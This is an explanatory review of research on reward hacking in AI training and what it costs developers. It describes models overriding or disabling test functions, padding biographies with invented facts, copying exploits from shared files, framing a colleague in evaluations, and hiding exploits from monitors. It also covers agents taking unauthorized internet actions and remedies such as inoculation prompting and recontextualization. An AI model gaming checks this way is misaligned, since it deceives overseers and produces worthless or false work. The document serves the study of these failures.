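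Liquid AI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its models had gamed coding tests. *What Liquid AI's test-cheating model means for you* (Owen, 2026) relies on a news report and leaves out which model it was, how the company detected the gaming and whether its response worked. The account confirms that another developer has had the problem but doesn't indicate how large the problem is.

The best-known training interruptions of 2026 had a different cause. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after agents in test environments took unauthorized actions on the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them, taking care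 not to give the model an incentive to evade it. Most training has resumed, but some environments are still waiting for human review and others for a better version of the classifier.

A pause for security reasons shouldn't count toward the cost of exploited rewards, but it does show that withdrawing an environment can take weeks of work. It also shows that tracing behavior back to particular environments is hard, even with full access to the training records. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic could not find a single root cause. It suggests, only as a hypothesis, that updated training environments explain why the behavior has become less common in its newer models.

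### The parts of the bill

The simplest direct cost is the compute used for rollouts that involved copying. CodeWorld received 35% of the rollout capacity in Maco-RL's second training stage. If the early run had the same allocation, the 12.33% of CodeWorld rollouts that involved copying used about 4.3% of total rollout capacity (0.35 × 12.33%). The developer would have paid for this compute whether or not the prompt allowed copying.

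That 4.3% probably understates the waste, because exploits also reduce what the model can learn from the honest rollouts beside them. Training on exploits wastes compute too, since an update that reinforces copying uses as much as any other. To undo such an update, the developer must either train further on a repaired environment or return to an earlier checkpoint. Returning to a checkpoint discards everything learned since, as the three restarts in Maco-RL did.

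Repairs can also take compute. Maco-RL allocates compute using each task's initial success rate, measured over eight rollouts. After a leak, some of those rates are wrong. Measuring them again for all 3,122 CodeWorld tasks would take almost 25,000 rollouts, the number used in 98 updates. In its comparison of mixed training with separate training for each task type, the team counted 12,572 GPU-hours for the mixed run, including 3,993 for this initial screening. The total includes restarted work but doesn't list it separately.

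People also have to find and fix the flaws. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes for each task they changed. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, once in each of two settings, and still found exploits in 23.

Language models make this work cheaper but not yet reliable. Rajan's checks on SWE-bench Verified cost $14.36 in model calls. Repairs were harder, because 61.9% of the new tests that a model wrote rejected the official fix. Adding such a test to a training environment would penalize honest solutions, which might be worse than leaving the flaw in place. In one run, an AI judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1. Rajan later got better results by keeping only tests that accepted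 the official fix and rejected the wrong one, which produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

For a small run, staff time can cost more than compute. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes training on 24,000 coding problems with 48 Nvidia B200 chips for four days, or 4,608 chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $18,000, while 404 engineer-hours at an assumed $100 each would cost about $40,000. For frontier models, whose training runs are much larger, compute probably costs more than staff time. None of these reports gives the price of building an environment, so it's hard to estimate what a developer loses by withdrawing one.

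The most important cost is probably the learning that the compute would otherwise have produced. Measuring it requires a second run with the same model, tasks and budget but without the flaw, and none of these developers published one. Maco-RL's comparison runs vary the mix of tasks and the sampling method, but not the leaks. Developers can only disclose exploits they noticed, and they choose which of those to disclose. A company may prefer to write about a flaw it has fixed, and may not think a small leak is worth mentioning, so the published cases could be better or worse than the typical one.

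Rajan does not say how much weak tests harm training. The one controlled comparison that the audit cites on this question found a difference of only 0.20 points on problems outside the training set, so the harm may sometimes be small.

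## Controlled experiments: lost learning and contaminated data

A few research teams have trained the same model with and without an exploit in small environments where the true reward is known. The developers' accounts don't include this comparison.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The model wrote a Python solution and earned 3 points if it passed all the tests, plus 0.5 points if the code compiled. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model's answer contained its own function with that name, Python ran the model's version instead of the real one. The prompt didn't describe this flaw or say whether the model could use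 it. As a control, they trained the same model on the same problems without the flaw.

In an earlier version of the experiment, each run lasted 200 steps, with one weight update per step. Before training, the model tried to replace the test function in only 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the exploit after about 80 to 100 steps, and then used it more and more. On problems outside the training set, the trained model exploited the flaw in about 79% of all its answers, against about 0% for the control. In another 14%, it solved the problem and replaced the test function anyway. Some of its replacement functions returned immediately, and others printed results without checking them. In the later version, all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems learned the exploit.

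The difference in rewards explains this. By the time the exploit usually spread, the model could solve about 35% of its problems honestly. An honest attempt that compiled therefore earned about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points on average, while a successful exploit earned 3.5.

### Compute spent after the discovery

A 200-step run took about three hours on four Nvidia H200 chips, or 12 GPU-hours. If every step uses the same amount of compute, a run that discovers the exploit at step 80 uses 60% of its compute, or 7.2 GPU-hours, after the discovery. A run that discovers it at step 100 uses 6 GPU-hours afterward. At 256 rollouts per step, a run generates between 25,600 and 30,720 rollouts after discovering the exploit.

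This is the most compute that a developer could have saved by stopping the run at the discovery. The actual waste after that point was smaller, because exploits were a minority at first and some of the remaining rollouts were honest attempts. But in some runs the share of correct answers later fell, so the model lost skills it had learned before the discovery, and some of the earlier compute was wasted too.

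The later runs lasted 400 steps and took 8 to 12 GPU-hours. If the model discovered the exploit at the same point, 75% to 80% of the compute, or 6 to 9.6 GPU-hours, would have come afterward. How much compute a developer wastes depends largely on how long the run continues before someone reads the rollouts.

The timing of the discovery also varies a lot. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs, most of them with the same flaw, and recorded when at least half of the rollouts in a step used an exploit. They counted some correct answers with a rigged test function as exploits, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the 79% above. When they used the median of five runs to predict the median of five others with identical settings, the prediction was off by about 24% on average. An estimate of wasted compute based on a handful of runs is at least that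 uncertain.

Training settings can substantially change when a model discovers the exploit. Generating more rollouts per problem could lead to earlier discovery, probably because the model had more chances to find the exploit. Starting with easy problems also tended to make discovery earlier. Deng and colleagues designed four problem orderings to delay the exploit, and these postponed it by 96.6% on average compared with four simpler orderings. In a 200-step run, a delay of that size would move discovery from step 90 to about step 177, when little compute is left to waste.

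Wong and colleagues found that runs were less likely to learn the exploit when the training set had more easy problems. Only 60% of unmonitored runs on the easiest set learned it, and on average it appeared about 70 steps later than on the standard set. This result and the seemingly conflicting finding about starting with easy problems both fit the explanation that honest successes compete with exploits for reinforcement. An easy set provides honest successes throughout training, whereas an easy-first ordering leaves the hard problems for the end, when honest successes are rare.

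### How much less the model learned

The most direct test of lost learning is to remove the flaw after training and count the problems each model can solve. In one set of runs, Wong and colleagues had a language model judge each answer and deduct points for suspected exploits, but in most runs the model learned the exploit anyway. These models solved slightly more test problems than before training, but far fewer than the control. With a more capable judge, the models hacked less and solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% under the original judge. The exploit may not explain the whole difference, since a judge that penalizes honest answers by mistake also interferes with learning.

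Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, reran the environment to study how a developer should allocate a limited number of expensive checks. They took a saved copy of the model from step 80 of an unchecked run, when 24.2% of rollouts used the exploit, and trained it for 40 more steps under various checking schemes. With no checks, 53.4% of rollouts in the last ten steps used the exploit and 37.0% solved the problem. With a check on every rollout that passed, 3.1% used the exploit and 42.1% solved the problem.

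That is a gap of about five percentage points, but it comes from one run of each kind. In three more runs with the full checks, the share of correct answers ranged from 32.5% to 40.8%. A comparison of three pairs of runs found no consistent loss. In each pair, one scheme almost eliminated the exploit, while the other left it in 36% to 52% of rollouts. Under the first scheme, the share of correct answers was 1.6 and 0.7 points lower in two pairs and 1.6 points higher in the third.

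One reason may be that this exploit doesn't get in the way of solving the problem. In the unchecked run, 98.3% of answers defined their own test function, including every correct answer, so the model was still writing real solutions and adding a fake test. The runs may also have been too short to show a loss. They lasted 40 steps at a quarter of the original peak learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and accuracy on unseen LeetCode problems barely moved even when hacking was widespread.

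An exploit that competes with the intended task can do much more damage. Wong and colleagues built another environment in which the model wrote one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward combined a detail score based on the number of checkable claims, the share of those claims that a Wikipedia excerpt supported, and a language model's rating of the writing. These counted equally in the control, but detail counted twice in the flawed version, and the model learned to pad its paragraphs with invented dates, places and awards.

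| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Before training | Control | Detail counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail (15 claims or more = 1) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Share of claims supported | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Writing quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

Training without the flaw doubled the share of supported claims, and training with it halved the share. Multiplying the averages gives a rough idea of what a reader would receive. The control produced about 5.6 claims per biography, of which 2.7 had support, while the exploiting model produced about 14 claims, of which 1.6 had support. (Some of the unsupported claims may be true, because the excerpt was short.)

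This example also shows how much the answer depends on the choice of true reward. The team measured performance by the equally weighted total, on which the exploiting model improved from 0.96 to 1.46. Anyone who cares mainly about accuracy would say that 200 steps of training made the model worse.

In a third environment, the model answered medical questions and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. The best judge cut this exploit by about 23 percentage points, back to the control's level, without affecting how well the model answered questions that contained no guess. So some exploits seem to interfere little with learning, at least in runs of this length.

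### When the exploit replaces the solution

In Countdown-Code's arithmetic puzzles, the exploit usually replaces the solution. The standard prompt states that the model will earn a reward only if the test passes, but not whether it may change the test.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models on the puzzles by reinforcement learning alone. Six of them never learned the exploit, though it was always available, and got better at the puzzles. A flawed reward can therefore still teach the intended task if the model doesn't find the flaw. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did find it, and their true reward stopped rising at about the time the exploit appeared. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-3B used the exploit in 60.7% of all its answers, so it solved at most 39.3% of the puzzles honestly.

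In a closer comparison with the same model, Li and colleagues started two runs from the same weights, when about a quarter of rollouts used the exploit, and gave them different checking schemes. After 40 steps, one run used the exploit in 50.1% of its rollouts and the other in 0.1%. The run that had almost stopped using the exploit solved 5.3 percentage points more of the unseen puzzles (95% interval 3.9 to 6.7). The interval accounts only for differences between puzzles, so another pair of runs could give a different result.

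A five-point loss after 40 steps is modest. The largest losses in the puzzle experiments occurred in models whose training data already contained exploits.

### A filter that keeps the exploits

Khalifa and colleagues kept only the o4-mini puzzle answers that passed the test. This removed about 400 failures but none of the successful exploits, so roughly 187 of the remaining 15,599 answers (1.2%) were exploits.

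The team trained models on this data for five passes and then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B had not adopted the exploit under reinforcement learning alone. After imitating o4-mini, they still almost never used it at first, but they began to within 100 steps, and in the final evaluation they used it in over 96% of their answers. Their true reward fell as the exploit spread, so they were no longer producing solutions that they had been able to find.

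When the team removed the exploits, which made up 1.2% of the data, and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, the hack rate stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, meaning the model solved most of the puzzles. With the exploits included, the hack rate was 96.3% when the model always chose its most likely next word and 85.0% when it sampled more freely. Even at the lower rate, the true reward could be at most 0.15. The two results were measured slightly differently, one during training and one afterwards, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 0.6.

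The examples also influenced which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the check in test.py, a method that appeared in o4-mini's answers. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat on its own, always changed the target instead. This suggests that the larger model learned a particular trick from the data as well as a general tendency to cheat.

Not every model was so susceptible. Llama3.1-8B, from Meta, had the same contaminated training and almost never used the exploit. Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B used it in less than 20% of their answers. To find out whether such models had simply seen too few exploits, the team built smaller datasets of exactly 2,000 answers and varied only the share that used an exploit. These are the approximate hack rates that three small models reached after reinforcement learning:

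| Model | 5% exploits in the data | 10% or 20% exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

A higher share of exploits made all three models start hacking earlier. It also raised the final hacking rate for the two Qwen models, but not for Llama3.2-3B.

The share of exploits seems to matter more than their number. Llama3.2-3B's hack rate stayed below 20% after training on about 187 exploits among 15,599 answers, but reached about 80% after training on only 100 exploits among 2,000. The larger dataset also contained far more honest solutions, which may have reduced hacking by making the model better at the puzzles. The results for Qwen2.5-3B are consistent with this. Its hack rate was about 60% after reinforcement learning alone, but about 19% when it had first trained on data that was 95% honest. Contaminated data can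 therefore be better than no data, although clean data would presumably be better than either.

Filtering by the true reward requires a reliable check, which is easy for arithmetic. It also takes fairly little work, since the developer checks each answer only once, before training begins. In the puzzles, a developer could even skip checking the arithmetic, because every exploit changes something that an honest solution leaves alone. Comparing the returned files with the originals would catch them all.

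Bad fixes are harder to spot in ordinary software, because they can change exactly the same files as good ones. Rajan's audit of the SWE-smith data found that the share of wrong fixes was at least five times the 1.2% contamination that was enough to ruin Qwen2.5-7B on the puzzles. Any honest mistakes among those fixes might not teach a model to cheat, though.

### Exploits that spread through a shared file

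Exploits can also spread from one model to another without any training, if the second model reads the first one's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with AI agents whose weights never changed. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong answer in its visible tests, so every correct solution would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% broke these rules to make the faulty test pass. These agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments.

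Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 and gave them a shared file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic system marked each submission as accepted or rejected based on whether it passed the visible tests. Because the test was faulty, the system rejected correct solutions and accepted exploits. Among agents who saw an accepted exploit in the file, 94% used an exploit themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. They wrote their own exploit code rather than copying a teammate's.

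The effect is real, but its size depends on the comparison. In the live teams, nobody had assigned which agents would see an exploit. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on, which makes an agent working on them more likely both to see an exploit and to use one. Vaid avoided this difficulty in later experiments by planting the file's contents, and 81 of 84 agents copied a planted exploit that the file marked as accepted.

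The 4% figure is less stable. In another experiment with the same model, 44% of agents used an exploit when the file contained no accepted exploits, and 96% did when it contained one. A likely reason for the high starting rate is a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who read that sentence while working alone, 30 of 68 used an exploit, compared with 4 of 68 who worked in a team with an empty file and without the sentence.

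Catching an exploit after it had entered the file helped only partly. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the agent responsible, the share of agents who copied the exploit fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 exploits, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them used an exploit anyway. The file still contained working code that got past the test, even when the exploit was labeled "rejected."

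The models also differed widely. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted exploit, it never used one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. For gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, a single accepted exploit raised the rate from 17% to 58%. The 94% therefore applies to one model in one kind of team and shouldn't be taken as a general rate for AI agents.

This kind of contamination fits the definition of a direct cost well. Restoring the agents' weights would not help, because they haven't changed and the exploit would still be in the file. The effect also seems to fade when agents no longer see the exploit. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted exploit cheated again on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Deleting exploits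 from the file might therefore repair the damage, but Vaid did not test this.

The experiments are less informative about how much damage the exploits do. Vaid counted broken rules and did not measure how well the programs worked otherwise. An agent that writes special code for one faulty test may still have solved the rest of the problem correctly. The exploit would be more harmful in a real project, where other agents might build on the accepted code, but the size of that loss is unknown.

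The instructions forbade the exploit in every experiment, yet agents who copied it often mentioned in their written explanations that the system had accepted it. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents used an exploit when the file carried no labels, compared with 82% when the file marked the exploit as accepted. An automatic label can apparently act as unintended permission.

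## Controlled experiments that declare the exploit permitted

The label in Vaid's experiments seems to have permitted the exploit by accident, but other researchers permit it deliberately. They add a sentence to the training prompt saying that the exploit is acceptable or even wanted, then remove it after training and measure what the model does. Most of them want to know whether the model still cheats or becomes misaligned in other ways. Some also recorded how often the model used the exploit during training and how well it did the real task afterward, which helps measure the direct costs.

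### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting started in supervised training, where a model learns to reproduce a fixed set of answers. Suppose a developer has programming problems with answers, and some of the answers only return the value that the visible test expects. The developer keeps the answers unchanged but adds a sentence to each problem, for example telling the model that its code "should only work on the provided test case". The model then trains on the altered problems as usual. When people later use the model, their prompts don't contain the sentence.

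The explanation in *Inoculation Prompting* is that a model that already cheats when told to has little left to learn from examples of cheating. As a simplified case, suppose the model chooses between an exploit and an honest answer, and each has an internal score that determines its probability. Training on an example of the exploit raises the exploit's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model would have given the exploit anyway. If the instruction to cheat raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.90, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

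If reduced pressure explains the protection, the prompts that elicit the most cheating before training should protect best. In four test cases, the correlation between elicitation and protection ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, none of the prompts made the base version of Qwen 2, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, cheat, but some of them still protected it. Reduced pressure therefore can't be the whole explanation.

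In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation that depends less on elicitation: a language model has a default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions, which also influences its behavior under every other prompt. In their account, training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default changes the default itself, so the new behavior spreads, while training under a prompt that evokes a very different persona mostly changes that persona. They trained 120 models on four behaviors, including reward hacking, under 15 prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The farther a prompt moved them, the more the trained behavior stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

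They also changed the distance deliberately, by first training a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default. The reward hacking it later learned under that prompt spread to other prompts. The gap between its hack rate under the training prompt and its average rate under other prompts shrank from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. On this account, a permission that reads like an ordinary instruction may protect poorly against this spread, and an earlier stage of training can unintentionally weaken the protection.

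### Permission for answers that already exist

*Inoculation Prompting* trained a model on coding answers that all hard-coded the visible test, and counted a new answer as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. Two of the four permissive prompts left the model better at writing correct code than before training. When half of the training answers were honest, all four did. They also worked better than training normally and then asking for a general solution when the model is used.

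In this kind of training, the answers exist before training begins, so permission cannot create more exploits and only changes what the model learns from them. Contaminated data is therefore the direct cost that permission can most plausibly reduce. The developer doesn't need to know which answers are bad, because performance on the tasks did not drop significantly when the researchers added the sentence to clean data, although one model became worse at following instructions. Khalifa and colleagues did not test permission on o4-mini's puzzle answers, where 1.2% contamination did so much damage.

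The method requires the developer to know what kind of cheating to expect, and small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In an experiment on models agreeing with users' mistaken math, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct." Preliminary experiments suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. Two of the six models also became more willing to produce the unwanted behavior when asked. One of them, Qwen 2.5, hacked tests more often on request and complied more often with other harmful requests.

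Earlier work that Jose and Stastny cite suggests that more complicated exploits need more specific prompts. A model trained on realistic, subtle reward hacks became misaligned even with a prompt asking it to reward hack whenever it could. The only prompt that removed the misalignment closely followed the instructions used to produce the training answers. A developer who has such instructions already knows a lot about the exploit, and might do just as well to remove those answers.

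### Permission while the model writes its own answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and the prompt affects what it writes. A developer would look for a prompt that elicits a lot of cheating in supervised training, but in reinforcement learning that prompt fills the run with exploits. As the 16-rollout example showed, the model learns nothing about the task from a group in which every rollout exploits the test.

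Khalifa and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, both of which exploited heavily after imitating o4-mini's answers. They added a description of the loophole to every training prompt and removed it for testing. Both models used the exploit in nearly 100% of training rollouts and almost never in testing. The method worked by that last measure, but almost none of the roughly 160,000 rollouts in each training run (4,000 puzzles, eight rollouts each, five passes) contained an honest solution.

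For Qwen2.5-7B, the true reward fell early in training and recovered only in part. The recovery presumably shows up on puzzles without the added text, since the true reward would stay near zero if the model exploited almost every test. Khalifa and colleagues compared this with other remedies, all of which kept the hack rate below 20%:

| Remedy | What happened to the true reward |
|---|---|
| Remove exploits from the imitation data beforehand | Reached about 0.78, the highest |
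| Deduct reward for each detected exploit | Recovered and kept improving |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Mild instruction not to change the test | Settled near 0.40 |
| Strict instruction not to change the test | Fell to zero |

Permitting the exploit appears to have done less harm than strictly forbidding it. The two best remedies changed the data or the reward and kept the prompt the same. They suit the puzzles, where comparing files catches every exploit, but a developer who can't detect exploits as reliably may have to choose among the worse options.

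Wong and colleagues tried inoculation prompting in the earlier version of their LeetCode experiment, in which a model could replace the function that tested its code. They trained three models with each of several prompts. One prompt gave passing the tests as the sole objective, another described the task as a search for flaws in the training environment, and a third explained exactly how to replace the test function. They also combined the explanation with the other prompts. Because the model wrote its answers under these prompts, the team expected it to learn the exploit in every run, and it did in all but one.

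When tested without the permission, some of the trained models rarely used the exploit, while others used it almost as often as models trained without inoculation. With only three runs per prompt, it is hard to tell how much of this variation came from the wording and how much from chance. The most protective prompt, which combined the order to pass the tests with an explanation of the flaw, also reduced performance the most on problems without the flaw, probably in part because a model that knows about the exploit from the start uses it sooner and practices less. A developer who can write such an explanation could also repair the function.

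In the same experiment, a penalty based on an exact detector reduced the exploit rate to about zero, and the penalized models solved more problems than the control. The corrected reward therefore did better than permission on both measures, but few real environments have an exact detector.

Zhao and colleagues instead try to stop the exploit from spreading by adding a training penalty that keeps the model's reference persona from changing. In their reinforcement learning experiment, this cut reward hacking from 42–55%, depending on the prompt, to at most 0.2%, and the model kept its accuracy gains. The direct costs of such a run would still depend on how many training rollouts used the exploit.

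### Where the permission enters

A training run uses the prompt both when the model writes an answer and when the algorithm adjusts the weights to make that answer more or less likely. Inoculation prompting in the puzzle and LeetCode experiments included the permission at both steps, while recontextualization includes it only at the second. The model writes its answers under a neutral or strict prompt, a program scores them, and the developer swaps in a more permissive prompt for the update.

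Swapping the prompt before the update changes what the model learns. Suppose the developer tells the model not to hard-code the tests, and it writes an honest solution. If the update pairs that solution with a prompt that permits any approach, the model learns to be honest even when it is allowed to cheat. If the model hard-codes the tests anyway, the same swap teaches it to cheat only when permitted.

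The researchers who developed the method tested different combinations with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks had scoring rules that were easy to game, such as counting certain words in a thank-you note. The model wrote 50 answers for each task, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one. They then measured how much the trained model gamed the rules under ordinary prompts.

| Prompt while writing | Prompt for the update | Gaming after training |
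|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Increased |
| Permissive | Permissive | Increased |
| Neutral or strict | More permissive | Fell |
| Permissive | Less permissive | Increased strongly |

The prompt used to generate the answers determines how many exploits are available for selection. If each answer has a chance *h* of using an exploit, the chance that at least one of 50 does is 1 − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰. For *h* = 1%, that is about 39%. If permission raises *h* to 5%, the chance rises to about 92%, and an exploit usually becomes the training example because it probably scores highest. A strict prompt that lowers *h* to 0.2% reduces the chance to about 10%. The prompt used for the update can't change how many exploits the current batch contains, because the model has already written its answers.

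Permission at the writing stage raises the direct costs because it makes exploits more common, which wastes compute and puts more bad answers into any dataset the developer keeps. Permission at the update stage adds little to them by comparison, and a strict prompt at the writing stage may even save compute. But a strict prohibition drove the true reward to zero in the puzzle experiments, which is a reason not to rely on this too much. The last combination in the table is especially harmful, since in the recontextualization experiments it could produce a reward hacker even when the reward was entirely accurate.

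In a coding experiment, researchers gave a model three tests for each problem, the first of which was always wrong, and rewarded it for the number it passed. Ordinary training led the model to write code to pass the faulty test. The best results came from telling the model never to hard-code tests while it wrote its answers, then replacing that instruction with one to do anything to pass the tests when updating the model on those answers. In another experiment, which rewarded both good answers and flattery, models trained with this kind of prompt change, called recontextualization, flattered less than ordinarily trained models and wrote answers of equal quality.

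Recontextualization can also do worse than ordinary training. One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on email replies, using a reward that favored lies unless a lie detector caught them. When the detector caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut the share of deceptive replies from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization cut it only to 6.0%. The average true reward was 1.90 with ordinary training and 1.71 with recontextualization. The difference in deception is small relative to the variation between runs, but the difference in reward is somewhat clearer. If the reward is already good, there is little misbehavior to protect against, and the mismatched prompts may make learning harder.

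With a weaker detector that caught 70% of lies, recontextualization seemed to do much better than ordinary training. The researchers later found that part of this advantage came from a side effect of GRPO, their training algorithm. GRPO uses the ratio between an answer's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it, and an answer can drop out of the update if that ratio is too far from 1. Swapping the prompts often pushed the ratio out of range, so many answers had no effect and the model changed less. When the researchers imposed similar ratios on ordinary training, or swapped in random prompts unrelated to lying, the results were comparable. They now recommend a different calculation.

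This correction weakens the evidence that the prompt's meaning mattered in the lie-detector experiment. It doesn't affect the word-counting and coding experiments, which used supervised updates without this ratio. In the word-counting tasks, unrelated prompts did not work.

Recontextualization also made some models worse at following instructions. In the lie-detector experiment, the model lied in only about 25% of its replies at the start, but the update paired every reply with an instruction to lie. A model could learn from this that it doesn't have to do what the prompt tells it. Recontextualized models also misbehaved less when the researchers explicitly asked them to misbehave, which would make them less useful to a developer who wants a model to find the flaws in a training environment.

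### Exploits without misalignment

If the two kinds of cost are separate, some models should use exploits constantly without becoming misaligned. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports several such models. The three researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to reproduce a 2025 study by Anthropic. By their account, that study showed that models became broadly misaligned after learning to hack Anthropic's real training environments. Outsiders could not check the result directly because they did not have Anthropic's models or environments.

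The Institute's team used four open models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, and programming problems with three known exploits. In some runs, the prompt described the exploits but told the model not to use them. In others, the models first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that mentioned the exploits. All four models learned to hack under most settings when the prompt described the exploits. With the documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to hack, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models didn't.

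Misalignment was much less consistent. The team averaged several tests into one score, using a strict judge that did not count confused or nonsensical answers. Among the most misaligned models from the runs with prompt descriptions, this score was only 4.0% to 6.4%. Most of the increase came from two tests, including one in which a model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. An Olmo model trained on the documents framed the colleague in 65% of attempts. The largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned than before when the team combined the documents with the descriptions. All of these models used exploits heavily.

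In an appendix, the team also tested the effect of permission by training the smallest Olmo model six times with a different addition to the prompt each time. The additions included "please hack" instructions, a statement that hacking was okay, a neutral sentence and an instruction not to hack. All six models learned to hack. The models encouraged to hack learned fastest, and the one told not to hack learned last. The team saw no clear protection against misalignment. The highest scores on the two most sensitive tests came from runs with inoculation prompts, but the appendix uses that name for all the variants, so this doesn't necessarily mean permission made misalignment worse.

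Jose and Stastny, who found that permission did protect against misalignment, had a stronger experiment for this question. They ran five training runs per condition, while the Institute's team ran one, and they used a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters. Their models also became more misaligned without permission, so there was misalignment for permission to prevent. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that a setting in their appendix experiment probably held misalignment down. The studies agree more on the direct costs. In both, models learned the exploit with or without permission, and in the Institute's runs encouragement made them learn it faster. We can't determine from either study how much programming skill the exploit displaced. Jose and Stastny deliberately gave their problems wrong tests, so a correct solution could not earn the reward.

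They also tried to grant permission in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model seemed to accept this view, since it spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debates, and approved of its own exploits. But once it had learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with documents and 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without. Models trained on the documents also learned to hack sooner, usually within 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps, so this form of permission increased both kinds of cost. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment that they were supposed to break.

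Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, did the opposite and taught a model that the exploit was wrong. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a written constitution of five rules, including never to game an evaluation. They used artificial documents, example answers and then reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the rules. Next they trained the model on programming environments that it could hack. They measured hacking on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating.

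The original model's hack rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution learned to hack too. Mixing in questions about the constitution, which took up about a quarter of each training step, did not reduce the hacking. The character training did carry over somewhat to single-turn writing tasks that looked nothing like the training environments, where these models still hacked about half as often as the original model.

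Severe misalignment stayed near zero in all of the models. The constitution doesn't explain this, since the original model showed none either. On a milder test of harmful behavior by AI agents, hacking made the models slightly worse. Substantial reward hacking therefore caused little of the harmful change in disposition that inoculation prompting tries to prevent, but a developer would still have had to pay for the hacked rollouts.

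The constitution may even have increased a direct cost. On a set of tasks based on real software projects, AI monitors caught fewer of the exploits from models with the constitution, which appeared to hack on tasks where exploits are harder to spot. Exploits that a monitor misses can end up in training data or in a user's project. The team tested only one model and trained it once on each version of the constitution, so the effect could be specific to this case.

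### A proposal to reduce hacking in use

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* is motivated by the concern that inoculation prompting may fail. If the prompt always recommends the exploit, the model has no reason to keep reading it. Reinforcement learning may therefore favor models that ignore the prompt and hack regardless, and those models would keep hacking after the developer removes the prompt. As evidence that the method does not fully prevent hacking, Redwood Research mentions that Claude Opus 4.6, which was trained with inoculation prompting, still hacks on impossible tasks.

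The proposal is named after the channel that lets excess water escape safely from a dam. Before reinforcement learning, the developer would teach the model to want a high score on the current task, by whatever standard the developer or user describes. The developer could do this with artificial documents, example answers or the written description of the model's character. If the model then finds an exploit, training should reinforce this fairly harmless desire instead of a more dangerous one, such as a desire for power.

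When people use the model, the developer would satisfy its desire for a high score by telling it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Suppose a model can't get a program to pass its tests but could make the program exit early with a success signal. In training, it would use this exploit to get the score. In deployment, it would already be assured of the maximum score, so it could try to fix the program and admit failure if it can't. Redwood Research calls this satiation. It depends on the model believing the developer and still having some good motives to act on once the score no longer matters.

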